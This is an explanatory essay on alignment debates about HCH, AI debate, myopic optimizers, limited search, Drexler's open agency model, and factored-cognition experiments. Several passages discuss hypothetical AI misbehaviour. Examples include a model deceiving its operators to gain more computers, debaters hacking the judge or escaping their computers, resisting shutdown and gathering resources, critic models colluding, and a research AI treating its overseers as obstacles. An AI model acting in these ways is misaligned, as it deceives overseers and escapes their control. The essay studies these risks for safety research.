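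In one game, two players take turns setting n switches on or off, and the first player wins if the final settings satisfy a given formula. To work out whether the first player can force a win, a person who is given the formula and the settings so far asks one copy of themselves what happens if the next switch is on, and another what happens if it is off. On the first player's turn, the person answers yes if either copy says yes, and on the second player's turn, only if both do. Whoever receives a full set of settings only checks whether they satisfy the formula. The answer to the original question is always correct, though nobody needs to know anything about strategy. Mathematicians have proved that every problem in PSPACE can be translated into a game of this kind.

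This tree gets its power from exhaustive search. With 60 switches, it has 2^60 people at the bottom, one for each possible result. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an assembly can be very capable without strong search, and if anything it favours MIRI's side on that point. The search is harmless here because an exact formula defines what counts as a solution.

Nobody can build a tree of that size, so distillation would have to produce its answers with less computation. There is no mathematical guarantee that a network can learn to do so, and most complexity theorists believe that no fast general method exists. Small errors would also be a serious problem. Twenty switches already give 1,048,576 final settings. If the first player controls all of them, a single false "yes" at the bottom makes the final answer "yes". With a one-in-a-million error rate, a game that the first player can't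 win would produce a wrong answer about 65% of the time.

Debate is meant to avoid checking the whole tree. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues build on, a person judges an argument between two powerful AIs. Christiano hoped that a debate of n rounds would contain all the knowledge in a fast computation with n − 1 alternating turns. In the switch game, each AI would choose one player's moves, and the judge would have to check only the outcome they reached. But the judge can rely on that outcome only if both AIs play well, and they have to find the good moves somehow. The strong search then happens inside the models and doesn't appear in the debate transcript.

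Most important questions also can't be answered with a formula. Whether one transit design is better than another depends on judgments about people, money and the next ten years. The people at the bottom of the tree would have to make those judgments for every possible design in an exhaustive search, and they could misjudge any of them.

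## Views that accept strong search but limit its aim or range

Even if strong search has to happen somewhere, developers might still control what it selects for or which plans it considers. Around the time of the 2021 MIRI conversations, two such positions emerged between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's. Hubinger wanted to keep a powerful optimizer inside the model and give it an objective about only its own output. Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, and Richard Ngo thought search over a limited range of plans might be enough to end the period of danger.

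### An objective about the output

Hubinger proposed a model whose objective is to produce the answer that HCH would give. The proposal puts no limit on how powerfully the model can predict, plan and search. TekhneMakre took Hubinger to be proposing another assembly of short-sighted parts. Hubinger replied, in the thread under his November 2021 post, that he had a single optimizer in mind and that the only assembly was in HCH, which the model would try to imitate.

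A consequentialist reasoner scores an action a by u(f(a)), the value of its predicted result. Hubinger's optimizer instead picks the a that minimizes d(a, h), where h is HCH's answer and d measures how far a is from it. If someone asks for a plan to rebuild a power grid, finding h takes a lot of reasoning about the next thirty years, because HCH would reason about them too. But the model uses that reasoning only to work out h, and the effects of its answer don't change d(a, h).

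Researchers call the line between an agent and the rest of the world a Cartesian boundary, after Descartes, who separated the mind from the physical world. The agent receives observations and sends out actions across this boundary. For a model that answers questions, the action is the text of its answer. Hubinger's objective scores only these observations and actions, not the state of anything outside the boundary, such as the power grid.

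This matters when a lie today would improve later answers. Suppose honest answers would score 0.90 each day for matching HCH's. The model could instead send a message today that tricks its operators into giving it more computers. The message would score 0.10, but the extra computers would raise the score to 0.99 on each of the next 99 days. An agent that adds up its scores over all 100 days would send the message, because its total would be 98.11 instead of 90. Hubinger's optimizer compares only today's scores, 0.90 and 0.10, and gives the honest answer. He therefore expects it to have no incentive to deceive anyone.

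Hubinger also cited a proof by the alignment researcher Alex Turner about instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to make the same means useful, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. According to Hubinger, this tendency disappears when goals are about histories of actions and observations instead of states of the world.

Suppose an agent makes a first move and then has two more choices, with 8 possible outputs each. If it stays on, it can reach 64 different states of the world, and if its operators switch it off, it can reach only one. A goal picked at random from those 65 states nearly always favours staying on. If the random goal instead concerns the sequence of outputs, staying on has no advantage. Every first move begins 64 possible sequences, including the move that leads the operators to switch the agent off, because the later outputs still count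 even if they no longer do anything. But this result is about goals picked at random, and matching HCH is one particular goal, so a good imitator would grab resources if HCH would.

Hubinger agreed that an objective about actions wasn't quite enough. The agent might coordinate with similar agents by reasoning that they will all choose alike (acausal trade). It might also turn itself into a different kind of agent, or create other agents that lack its limits. He thought a decision theory called LCDT solved all these problems. An agent that follows LCDT decides as if its actions could not influence any other agent, so it never expects to gain anything by lying. But developers have to define what an agent is to specify LCDT, and Hubinger thought this made it too complicated to be the final answer.

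Yudkowsky said he was confused, and asked what makes a Cartesian boundary "robust", why such a boundary would stop an agent from trying to get more computing power, and whether Hubinger was imagining an old chess program with a known objective or a modern trained network. Hubinger called a boundary robust if the agent keeps essentially the same concept of its actions and observations whatever further facts it learns. A model might learn, for example, that its answers pass through a memory chip that other programs can write to. If its concept of its output isn't robust, it might start to count the contents of the chip as its output and look for other ways to change them. The boundary alone doesn't stop the agent from seeking more computing power, so the objective has to do that.

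In his reply to the last question, he narrowed the claim considerably. He was describing the kind of model that developers should aim for, and he treated the training that might produce one as a separate problem. The two are connected because training tends to produce models with simple descriptions, so a model that takes too long to specify is also hard to train.

Yudkowsky compared the first step of Hubinger's plan to belling the cat, after the fable in which the mice agree that a bell on the cat would keep them safe but none can say how to put it there. Hubinger expected the first step to be one of the easiest, and thought the hard part was getting training to produce the right kind of optimizer.

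TekhneMakre doubted that the ability to reason about distant results could be so easily separated from the pursuit of them. A model that answers questions about such results has to reason about them, TekhneMakre argued, and by default it will come to pursue some of them. Hubinger agreed "by default but not by necessity". TekhneMakre then asked for a training process that would not lead a model with this far-sighted ability to pursue aims of its own, and Hubinger said that this was where "all the action" was. So on Hubinger's own account, a good description of a safe optimizer still leaves the hardest work undone. Whether short-sighted training produces short-sighted aims has to be tested by experiment.

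### Going beyond HCH

Early in the thread, Hubinger conceded that imitating HCH is probably too weak for a pivotal act. He was willing to take Yudkowsky's microscopic machines as the standard, since an AI that couldn't design them probably couldn't do anything else pivotal either. He therefore needed a more powerful objective of the same form, and his best candidate was imitative generalization. The model has to output the hypothesis z that maximizes

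P(z) × P(D | z).

The prior, P(z), is how plausible HCH finds hypothesis z before seeing the data, D. The likelihood, P(D | z), is how probable z makes those data. Suppose D is a collection of hospital scans, and the model is looking for the best account of how a disease appears in them. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Hypothesis | HCH's prior | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
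| The sign described in textbooks | 0.5 | 10^-12 | 5 × 10^-13 |
| A faint pattern that nobody has noticed | 0.001 | 10^-6 | 10^-9 |
| A long list of arbitrary rules | 10^-20 | 10^-2 | 10^-22 |

The faint pattern wins. The result combines people's judgment of what is plausible with something in the data that no person knew. Hubinger thought this objective would go substantially further than HCH and still be safe for a myopic optimizer to pursue. He thought neither objective would be safe for an optimizer that isn't myopic.

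The prior is still a judgment, though, and a strong search can exploit it. Suppose a false but persuasive argument for the arbitrary rules raised HCH's prior for them from 10^-20 to 0.1. The product would rise to 10^-3, a million times that of the faint pattern. An optimizer needs no long-term goal to find that argument, because the objective rewards finding it immediately. This is the earlier problem of a large search selecting the judge's mistakes, and making the optimizer short-sighted doesn't solve it.

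Hubinger acknowledged a similar weakness in another of his candidates, AI safety via market making. In this proposal, one model predicts what a person will end up believing, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. He did not expect a myopic optimizer to be deceptive in either role, but suspected it would exploit the human approval signal in unsafe ways. He considered this a serious problem, though less bad than deception, and thought a later step of his plan might solve it.

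### Whether the danger moves into what the model imitates

John Wentworth thought that "myopia" described problems more than agents. If a short-sighted optimizer solves a far-sighted problem, such as a pivotal act, by outputting what HCH would say, then HCH has to do the far-sighted reasoning. HCH is then either dangerous or, as Wentworth thought more realistic, not capable enough. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say that finding a replacement that is both capable and aligned is about as hard as the whole alignment problem.

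In the same thread under evhub's post, dxu, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, turned this into a dilemma. Either the model's imitation of a process misses what makes the process useful, or it captures the whole process, including whatever makes it unsafe. Deception is one of many strategies that a good consequentialist reasoner can discover, and dxu doubted that training could remove it and leave the others intact. Dxu argued that only human values distinguish the strategies people want from the ones they don't, so a filter that could tell them apart would be as complicated as those values, and a simple rule like myopia would not be enough.

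Hubinger agreed that a model that imitates a deceptive process will be deceptive, so he proposed imitating a process that isn't deceptive. Developers can't run such a process directly because the candidates that might be both safe and competitive, such as HCH, are far too inefficient.

This left dxu asking what myopia adds if X is already safe, and where anyone would get a process that is both powerful and free of deception. Another alignment researcher, Steven Byrnes, gave a good answer to the first question. X may exist only as an idea that developers still have to turn into a trained network, and myopia is supposed to prevent training from introducing new dangers. The second question is harder. Hubinger's main example of a process that is probably safe was HCH, which he thought was too weak, and the more powerful objectives depend on a judge that the optimizer might fool.

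Edouard Harris, another commenter, restated the proposal using the example of a smart, trustworthy man named Bob. If software could run Bob's brain at a million times normal speed, he would have a million years of thinking time per calendar year, which ought to be enough to come up with a pivotal act. Without the technology to copy a brain, developers might train a model to imitate Bob's behaviour and speed that up. Yudkowsky answered that copies accurate enough for this would arrive many years after the world had ended in some other way, and that the imperfect copies available sooner would kill people once they scaled up to vast amounts of work. Harris suggested that anyone able to copy Bob that reliably could already build a general AI, and that someone else would have built one years earlier by an easier route. Yudkowsky said this was closer to his view.

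Hubinger considered that a legitimate reply to anyone who wants simple imitation. If training only checks that a model acts like Bob, it probably produces a model with some other objective that happens to yield similar behaviour. He wanted a model that tries to match what an amplified Bob would do. Such a model would keep trying in situations that training never covered. But the two models could behave identically throughout training, so developers who saw only their answers could not tell which one they had.

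### A level of ability below the danger

Shah agreed with more of MIRI's argument than Christiano did. In the log of his discussion with Yudkowsky, Shah expressed "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger, that high-impact plans require it and that people will build AI that produces such plans. He was more optimistic because he thought partial safeguards could raise the level of intelligence at which the reasoning becomes fatal. For example, if a system only writes plans, they lead to extinction only if they are too complicated for the people carrying them out to see where they lead. He thought such safeguards had a non-trivial chance of working up to the level of intelligence that a pivotal act requires. He also thought the reasoning might turn out to be aimed well enough without much effort, and he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest systems.

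Shah and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how AI would improve. Shah expected heuristics to become gradually less shallow until they added up to what Yudkowsky calls consequentialist planning, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If improvement is gradual, AI could for a time be good enough to help with alignment research but not yet able to defeat people. Shah wished Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent more of their debate on whether such help is possible.

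Yudkowsky thought that an AI that does alignment research better than people is dangerous because the work itself is so powerful, whatever method the AI uses. Ngo pointed out in the same log that people are general intelligences and are not all capable of destroying the world. He suggested that Yudkowsky was talking about the level of general intelligence that leads to destruction, while he was talking about what less general or less agentic systems can do. He still thought plenty of people would be willing to use narrow AI for things that could destroy the world.

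Yudkowsky suspected that people can hold this kind of optimism only by staying vague. They picture a helpful AI handing over complete recipes for factories that build microscopic machines when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem when asked how safe it would be. "An AI that just helps humans" describes both, so nobody notices that the example has changed. If someone instead describes megabytes of instructions for putting trillions of atoms in place, it is obvious that the AI is powerful and that no person could check what all the instructions are for. Vagueness doesn't show that limited search is too weak, but Yudkowsky reasonably demands that its supporters name one task and show that it is both large enough to matter and safe enough to attempt.

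### Four ways to argue about gun control

A discussion in the comments under the log made the idea of limited search more precise. It began when Byrnes objected to AI debate, arguing that if the debaters really try to win, they will think of breaking out of their computers and hacking into the judge or each other, and that if they don't try, they won't be capable of anything pivotal. Shah didn't see why not trying would make them incapable, since people seem very capable and don't usually "try" in the sense that includes taking over the world.

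Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded with four versions of a gun control debate in which a person's opponent says that guns don't kill people, people do. In the first version, the person gets angry and blurts out a reply almost by reflex. In the second, they choose a reply with some strategy. In the third and fourth, they search further (one can imagine them studying the judge's weaknesses), and only in the fourth would they go as far as taking over the world to win.

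According to Bensinger, the last three versions lie on a continuum. In each, the person searches for strategies that will get them what they want, but the versions differ in how widely the person searches and how efficiently they find the best strategies. Even the reflex requires some creative search, because the brain still has to come up with something angry to say.

Shah accepted that there is a continuum but didn't see why getting the risk of catastrophe below 50% would require AI at the far end of it. Bensinger asked how developers would limit the range of strategies or the quality of the search. If Shah thought something like reflexes would be enough, Bensinger wanted to know how the system would produce useful new science, since smart search surely had to be going on "somewhere" in it.

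Shah answered that he was describing a way people might survive despite behaving very recklessly, not proposing a plan. In his story, developers scale up their AI and use debate with no other safeguards. By luck, the AIs develop the second kind of trying but not the fourth before they can either set up a stable system for regulating AI or do better alignment research than any living researcher and reach a solution that people can trust. Shah thought the chance of disaster in this story might be 30% or 50%, but he called his estimate very unstable. He only wanted to know what Yudkowsky knew that ruled the story out.

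Byrnes withdrew his either-or claim, because an AI could also try to win while respecting the spirit of the rules. But he still thought straightforward debate training would more likely than not produce destructive aims. He argued that the reward would make some aspect of winning attractive to the AI and leave it indifferent to taking over the world until doing so helped it win. His argument is a good reason to doubt the most basic form of debate, but he left open how much the odds would improve if developers added features meant to shape the AI's motives.

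### Better heuristics within a fixed range

A commenter objected that people already search at the second level, yet nobody can establish a stable regime for governing AI or, by definition, do better alignment research than every existing researcher. The commenter concluded that a system that can do these things must contain a stronger search than the second level provides, and that it might not be a large step from there to a search that rates killing everyone highly.

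Shah agreed that one person reasoning at a human level couldn't carry out a pivotal act. But a search can become stronger by covering more kinds of plans or by getting better at finding good plans among the kinds it already covers. He thought it plausible that AI would gain more from the second, through better heuristics and intuitions.

Suppose a system is drafting a treaty, and its range consists of 2^40 drafts, about a trillion, none of which relies on threats or deception. Only one of them would work. If the system examines drafts at random, it will usually have to go through hundreds of billions to find it. If its heuristics can place the working draft among the thousand most promising, it has to examine at most a thousand. The system becomes about a billion times more efficient without considering any new kind of draft. AlphaGo Zero improved in this way, going from random play to far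 beyond any human player while considering only legal moves.

So better heuristics could take a system well past human ability without making its plans more extreme, which partly answers the objection. But this works only if the range contains a good enough plan and something keeps the range from growing. In Go, a few lines of code exclude illegal moves. No such code exists for a debate in ordinary language, where threats and hacking instructions are made of words, just as honest arguments are. The heuristics themselves would have to keep such ideas from coming up or succeeding. Shah thought this might happen without anyone arranging it, but he had no method for ensuring it.

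Shah and the commenter also disagreed about reflexes. The commenter thought that a system whose reflexes became powerful enough would no longer be running on reflexes, and would move up Bensinger's scale by itself. Shah said that whether an action is a reflex depends on the thinking behind it, whatever the action looks like. A person can reach into a transparent pipe for a sandwich without considering any alternatives, while an animal that lacks the right intuition might have to try several approaches before getting it. By the same logic, Shah conceded that reflexes on a large enough scale could carry out a pivotal act or cause human extinction. The absence of explicit search would therefore not be enough to make a system safe.

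### Ngo's substitution test

In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo proposed a test for the argument about random plans for curing cancer. He kept the argument as it was and replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster;
- write a Shakespeare-level poem;
- solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers;
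- found a billion-dollar company;
- cure cancer;
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company;
- take over the USA;
- solve the alignment problem;
- take over the galaxy.

Ngo said the argument clearly fails for chess, very likely fails for the poem and probably fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to suppose that it succeeds for the galaxy. The argument has the same structure in all four cases, so something else must determine where it starts to hold, and neither Raemon nor Wentworth had said what.

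Chess shows that a strong search for rare plans need not be dangerous. If a player has about 30 legal moves each turn, there are 30^40, or about 2^196, ways to choose 40 moves in a row, far more than the 2^60 plans in the earlier example. Very few of them beat a grandmaster, and chess programs find good moves by predicting where they lead. But no legal chess move harms anyone, so the search finds no plans that harm people. The danger in the other tasks must come from what their plans can contain, which the rarity of working plans tells us little about.

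Some commenters on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* thought that even a chess-playing AI could be dangerous. An arbitrarily powerful optimizer might drug its opponent, gather computers to check its calculations, and protect its servers against anyone who wanted to switch them off. Another commenter imagined an oracle whose best advice was to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, so that he would realize his affair was no longer a secret and lose gracefully. Ngo agreed that a more agentic system would win more reliably, but he argued that a system could play very well without being that agentic, so selecting for very good play needn't produce one that is. He wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be, and he thought the behaviour of an arbitrarily powerful one was very weak evidence of that.

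One commenter suggested that a task's safety depends on how easy it is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Founding a billion-dollar company is hard and closely tied to the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level.

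Another reply came closer to an answer. It argued that a program that is merely very good at trading stocks might make a billion dollars safely, but that if the company has to sell a real product in an established industry, the AI must outwit its competitors. The commenter thought it was only a small step from there to realizing that it could outwit people in general. Whether a task requires outwitting people is a better criterion than difficulty because it identifies something in the task that could lead a search towards harming people. By this standard, whether curing cancer is dangerous depends on how much of the job the AI does. An AI that only looks for molecules that stop a tumour doesn't need to predict what anyone will do, but one that also has to raise the money, run the trials and persuade regulators does.

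Ngo's hope depends on comparative advantage. He argued that humans took over the world before solving the Riemann hypothesis because human intelligence is better suited to building civilizations than to mathematics. He hoped that AI would be the reverse, able to do groundbreaking science while still being relatively bad at taking over. He also found it suspicious that Yudkowsky's line falls beyond what most people can do but not beyond what Einstein could. A critic replied that people may have taken over first because they cared more about it, and that a fair comparison would imagine a species whose main goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Ngo accepted that his reasoning stops being useful once a system could easily take over even if that were its weakest skill.

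AI progress since then has done little to settle where the line falls. A computer had already beaten the world chess champion in 1997. A 2024 experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that non-expert readers couldn't reliably distinguish AI poems from poems by famous poets, including Shakespeare, and tended to rate the AI poems higher. But pleasing ordinary readers is not quite the same as writing at Shakespeare's level. The Riemann hypothesis remains unproved, and no AI is known to have done any of the later tasks on its own. Ngo and most of his critics agreed that the first few tasks are fairly safe, so success at them isn't evidence for either side about the rest.

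### Research by human-like steps

Alignment research matters most to this dispute of the tasks on Ngo's list, because an AI that could do it safely might make a more dramatic pivotal act unnecessary. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, discussed this use of AI at length with Soares and published a summary in 2023, "Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty". They considered whether developers could train an AI to work as human researchers do and get research from it that makes a real difference.

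Soares thought the training would very probably go wrong unless developers took specific precautions, for which few ideas existed. In his view, the AI would acquire a dangerous tendency to pursue the means that serve almost any goal, such as gaining resources and avoiding interference, and would not absorb its developers' safety requirements deeply enough to restrain that tendency. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely than Soares did, at least for some ways of training the AI.

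Soares and Karnofsky disagree about what an AI learns when it is trained to do research. A good researcher keeps finding ways around obstacles, sometimes for years. In Soares's view, an AI that can do this has learned a general ability, and it may come to treat its overseers as obstacles too. Human researchers work this way without trying to take control of their laboratories, which supports Karnofsky's side. But people also have loyalties, habits and fears that limit their ambitions. An AI trained on the steps of their research might learn their persistence without their restraint, because records of how people solve problems rarely show it.

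### Strong parts without a single agent

Shah thought that a world in which AI improved mainly through better heuristics would look more like Comprehensive AI Services than like a single superintelligence. In that earlier proposal by Eric Drexler, many specialized systems do the work that people usually imagine one general agent doing. In "The Open Agency Model" (2023), Drexler described how such systems could take on large and consequential tasks together.

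He compares the arrangement to a human organization. Some models propose plans, and others criticize the plans and predict their effects. People choose among the plans with help from AI advisers. Other systems carry out the chosen plan as a set of limited tasks, and others monitor the results. The agency is "open" because people can inspect what passes between the parts and intervene.

This resembles the search for a weather station, with separate calls to propose, predict and judge. But each part of that search was small enough for a person to perform, while the parts of Drexler's agency could be far more capable than people. Drexler accepts strong search inside the models that write the plans. The agency is meant to be safe because no model both chooses a plan and carries it out, and because other models have a chance to find the plan's flaws.

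Soares's remark that the consequentialism is in the plan applies here too, so a lot depends on the critics. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that playing AIs off against one another stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. Drexler argued the same year that collusion is fragile among many systems with different knowledge and tasks, particularly if they have few ways to communicate and each makes only one decision.

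Even if the models don't collude, the critics have to differ from one another, because copies of one model would tend to miss the same flaws. Training ten different models costs far more than running ten copies of one, so a developer in a hurry would be tempted to use copies.

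## Experiments on breaking hard work into small steps

In his puzzle about Hessian-free optimization, Yudkowsky asks who finds the steps when nobody in the assembly understands the whole task. An experiment can help answer that only if nobody has worked out the steps beforehand. It should also compare the assembly with one worker who gets the same time or computing power, because most methods do better with more of either.

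### Algorithms and programming puzzles

In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues wrote out the steps themselves. In one of the five tasks, 64 items are shuffled the same way up to 63 times, and the model has to say where an item ends up. The procedure repeatedly halves the number of shuffles. It splits a question about 63 shuffles into two questions about 31: where the item is after the first 31, and where an item starting from there would be after another 31. It then looks up the last shuffle directly. Questions about 31 shuffles are split into questions about 15, and so on down to one.

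Amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers did. It used about twice as much computation per question, because the composite had to produce each answer before the model could learn it. But it needed much less expert help, calling the hand-written procedures between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. This is a good result for the loop, because training without an outside score could easily have led the model to produce nonsense. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

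Ought, a nonprofit research laboratory, ran experiments on this with human participants. It used the term "factored cognition" for solving a problem by splitting the thinking into many small pieces, each done by someone with little context. Its first tools followed the structure of HCH. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists several, including Mosaic, a web app in which people split questions into subquestions. According to Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), a second app, Relay, dropped the tree of questions so that researchers could see how people divide up work without it. The update also says that someone or something has to decide which piece of work to show each user next. Ought thought the system might have to treat that decision as another question to answer.

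Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors, had described relay programming as a game in which programmers take short turns working on a puzzle. One of his example puzzles is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes, counting itself. He was 75% confident that he could solve it alone in five hours, the equivalent of thirty ten-minute turns, but doubted he would get far in ten minutes.

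The puzzle becomes much easier once somebody notices that numbers made of the same digits become identical when those digits are sorted. The cubes 41063625, 56623104 and 66430125 all become 01234566. The next programmer, after reading a note about this, only has to sort the digits of each cube and count the matches. A participant in Ought's experiment remembered a similar case, in which a puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast test for primes that someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

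Relay programming limits each person's time, but everyone can still look at the whole puzzle. The players also have years of training, which Yudkowsky's one-day agents lack. Even so, Ought's work did not produce the clear demonstration Christiano had hoped for in 2018. A supporter of the approach later said they had never expected a small group to solve hard textbook exercises this way without extra tricks, such as automating the splitting or saving answers for reuse. The supporter thought Ought was looking for a success that would support the case for safety, not running a test whose failure would show the idea was wrong. That's a reasonable way to do early research, but it means the disappointing results are only weak evidence against factored cognition.

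Language models of the time often got individual steps wrong. EleutherAI's *factored cognition* reports that, in a test on nested arithmetic, a model answering directly got only about 15% of the simplest expressions right and made more mistakes as the nesting got deeper. At that rate, three independent steps would all be right less than 1% of the time. EleutherAI saw this as a major problem for the method, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

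### Summarizing books piece by piece

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried a task without an exact answer. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained GPT-3 to summarize novels far too long for it to read at once. A fixed program cut each book into passages, and the model summarized each passage. The program then joined the summaries and the model summarized those, repeating the process until one summary covered the book. Each round made the text five to ten times shorter, so three or four rounds could reduce hundreds of thousands of words to a few hundred. The model also saw earlier summaries from the same round, to give it some idea of the story so far.

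People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and training rewarded the model for the kind of summary they preferred. They judged each summary only against the text the model had summarized, which higher up the tree was itself a set of summaries, so they never had to read the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the same kind of data from people who had read the books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

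The final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores but were significantly better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

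Some of the mistakes came from splitting books into passages. In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. In a mystery, a detail in chapter two may not seem important until chapter thirty. Resentment between two characters may build through dozens of small slights, none important enough to include in a chapter summary. The summary of the whole book can therefore miss its main theme even if every passage summary is good.

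This real experiment showed the same problem as the example of the battery and the antenna. Errors also accumulated as the model combined summaries, and scores for whole books were significantly lower than scores for any of the smaller tasks. Training on the entire tree of tasks gave no better results than training on its first branch. Wu and colleagues thought that learning how to split up books might help with some of these problems, though probably not with themes spread thinly over many chapters. The experiment supports Christiano on how much human work supervision requires, but it is also a clear example of work on separate parts losing some understanding of the whole.

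### Wentworth's criticism

People who are more optimistic about HCH often begin with a task like choosing a house. A buyer with unlimited time could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities and compare safety, prices and walks. A buyer with many clones could send one to examine each feature of each neighbourhood, have others combine the reports, and then compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. In an online discussion, a critic replied that the example simply assumes the problem factors, meaning it splits into manageable pieces. Supporters accepted this, but added that in a larger safety scheme, the question that has to factor is how good an AI's proposed action is.

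John Wentworth argued against this assumption in 2022. He agreed that many problems can be split up, and gave assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. But a scheme for aligning AI has to split every subproblem that comes up, and a single one that people can't split may be enough to stop it. Wentworth also thought that what large organizations can do proves little if somebody inside them does a large part of the thinking. A hundred people can match one member's month of work by letting that member do it alone, but in HCH each person can do only a small part.

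Wentworth drew much of his evidence from ordinary workplaces. He said that people at the startups where he had worked, with about 20 employees each, generally shared the same aims and didn't try to take undeserved credit, but still had many coordination problems. He therefore doubted that a tree of copies of one well-meaning person would avoid such problems. He also expected answers moving up the tree to undergo the kind of selection Christiano had described, in which messages spread because people repeat them.

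Wei Dai, who had questioned Christiano's proposals before, thought Wentworth relied too heavily on the comparison with human institutions. He argued that economic theories usually attribute the inefficiency of organizations to conflicts of interest, which copies of one person needn't have. HCH also has an almost unlimited supply of free labour for coordination, while good managers are expensive. Wentworth replied that organizations have trouble working out who contributed what even when nobody lies about it, and that prices help with this because they carry information as well as incentives.

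Another participant gave an example from a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The residents trusted one another to report their exposure honestly, but still spent hours each week negotiating rules. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, which saved a great deal of negotiation. Nobody had been cheating, so the example supports Wentworth's view that people with shared aims still have to work to find out what others know. It also shows that a simple rule can greatly reduce that work.

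Another reply suggested that HCH could spend 90% or even 99% of its effort on organizing itself, which few human projects can do. Wentworth answered that HCH itself would have to do that organizing, and that designing good institutions and checking their members seemed about as difficult as alignment. This is his strongest reply, because the extra labour helps only if somebody in the tree can direct it. His evidence from human groups is a weaker guide to whether a long series of trained models might do better. He was much more optimistic about splitting up mathematics than about splitting up problems that involve the real world.

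Some people who replied to Wentworth thought that trading examples for and against factorization would never settle the matter. He preferred to use examples because existing organizations provide much more evidence than any experiment researchers have run. Neither kind of evidence is very informative about problems that require an idea nobody has had yet.

### A million moves without a mistake

By 2025, language models were good enough at small steps for a much longer test, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. In earlier experiments, leading models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

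In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move to a separate model call. The model received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. The rule was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model then had to write down its move and the new positions, which the program passed to the next call.

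Even one mistake in a thousand would ruin the attempt, since it would mean about 1,000 mistakes over the full run. The system therefore asked for several answers to each step and continued until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If k is 3 and the votes come in as A, A, B, A, A, voting stops after the fifth. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree on the same alternative, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

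p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

When p is 0.999, a lead of two leaves about one expected mistake in the whole run, and a lead of three leaves about 0.001. The average number of votes per move is approximately k / (2p − 1). These formulas give the following figures for a 95% chance of completing all the moves:

| Chance that one vote is wrong | Lead required | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 3.0 |
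| 1 in 100 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 10.0 |

The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, raising the lead from three votes to four allows about a thousand times as many steps. The total number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s for a task of s steps.

Short steps also keep the cost of voting down. If each call had to produce many moves, correct answers would have to match on every move, and fully correct answers would become rare. If one move in a hundred is wrong, the formulas imply that asking for 100 moves per call roughly doubles the total cost, while asking for 1,000 multiplies it by about 17,000. This calculation slightly overstates the advantage of small steps because it omits the cost of repeating the instructions and disk positions in every call.

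Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, with k set to 3. They discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

One move, number 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. In several answers, the model treated disk 14, at the bottom of the third peg, as the top disk. Voting fixes this kind of repeated mistake only if the right answer is the most common one. If the right answer came up 40% of the time and all other votes went to one wrong answer, requiring a larger lead would make the wrong answer more likely to win. The right answer would win 23% of the time with a required lead of three votes, and only 4% with a lead of eight.

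The result answers part of Wentworth's criticism and the worry about accumulating errors. A very long chain of local steps can be reliable if the steps are small, several independent answers can be collected for each step, and most of those answers are right. But the prompt already contained the rule for solving the puzzle, because Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested only how well models carry out a plan, not whether they can think of one. They report that models most often suggest this same rule when they aren't given a strategy, which isn't surprising for a famous old puzzle whose solution appears in textbooks.

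The puzzle is also easy to split into steps. Each call to the model needs only the positions of the 20 disks and the last move, however many moves came before. A few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle too. Yudkowsky never doubted that people who follow instructions can run a program, so making a million moves without an error doesn't answer his objection.

### Systems that find their own steps

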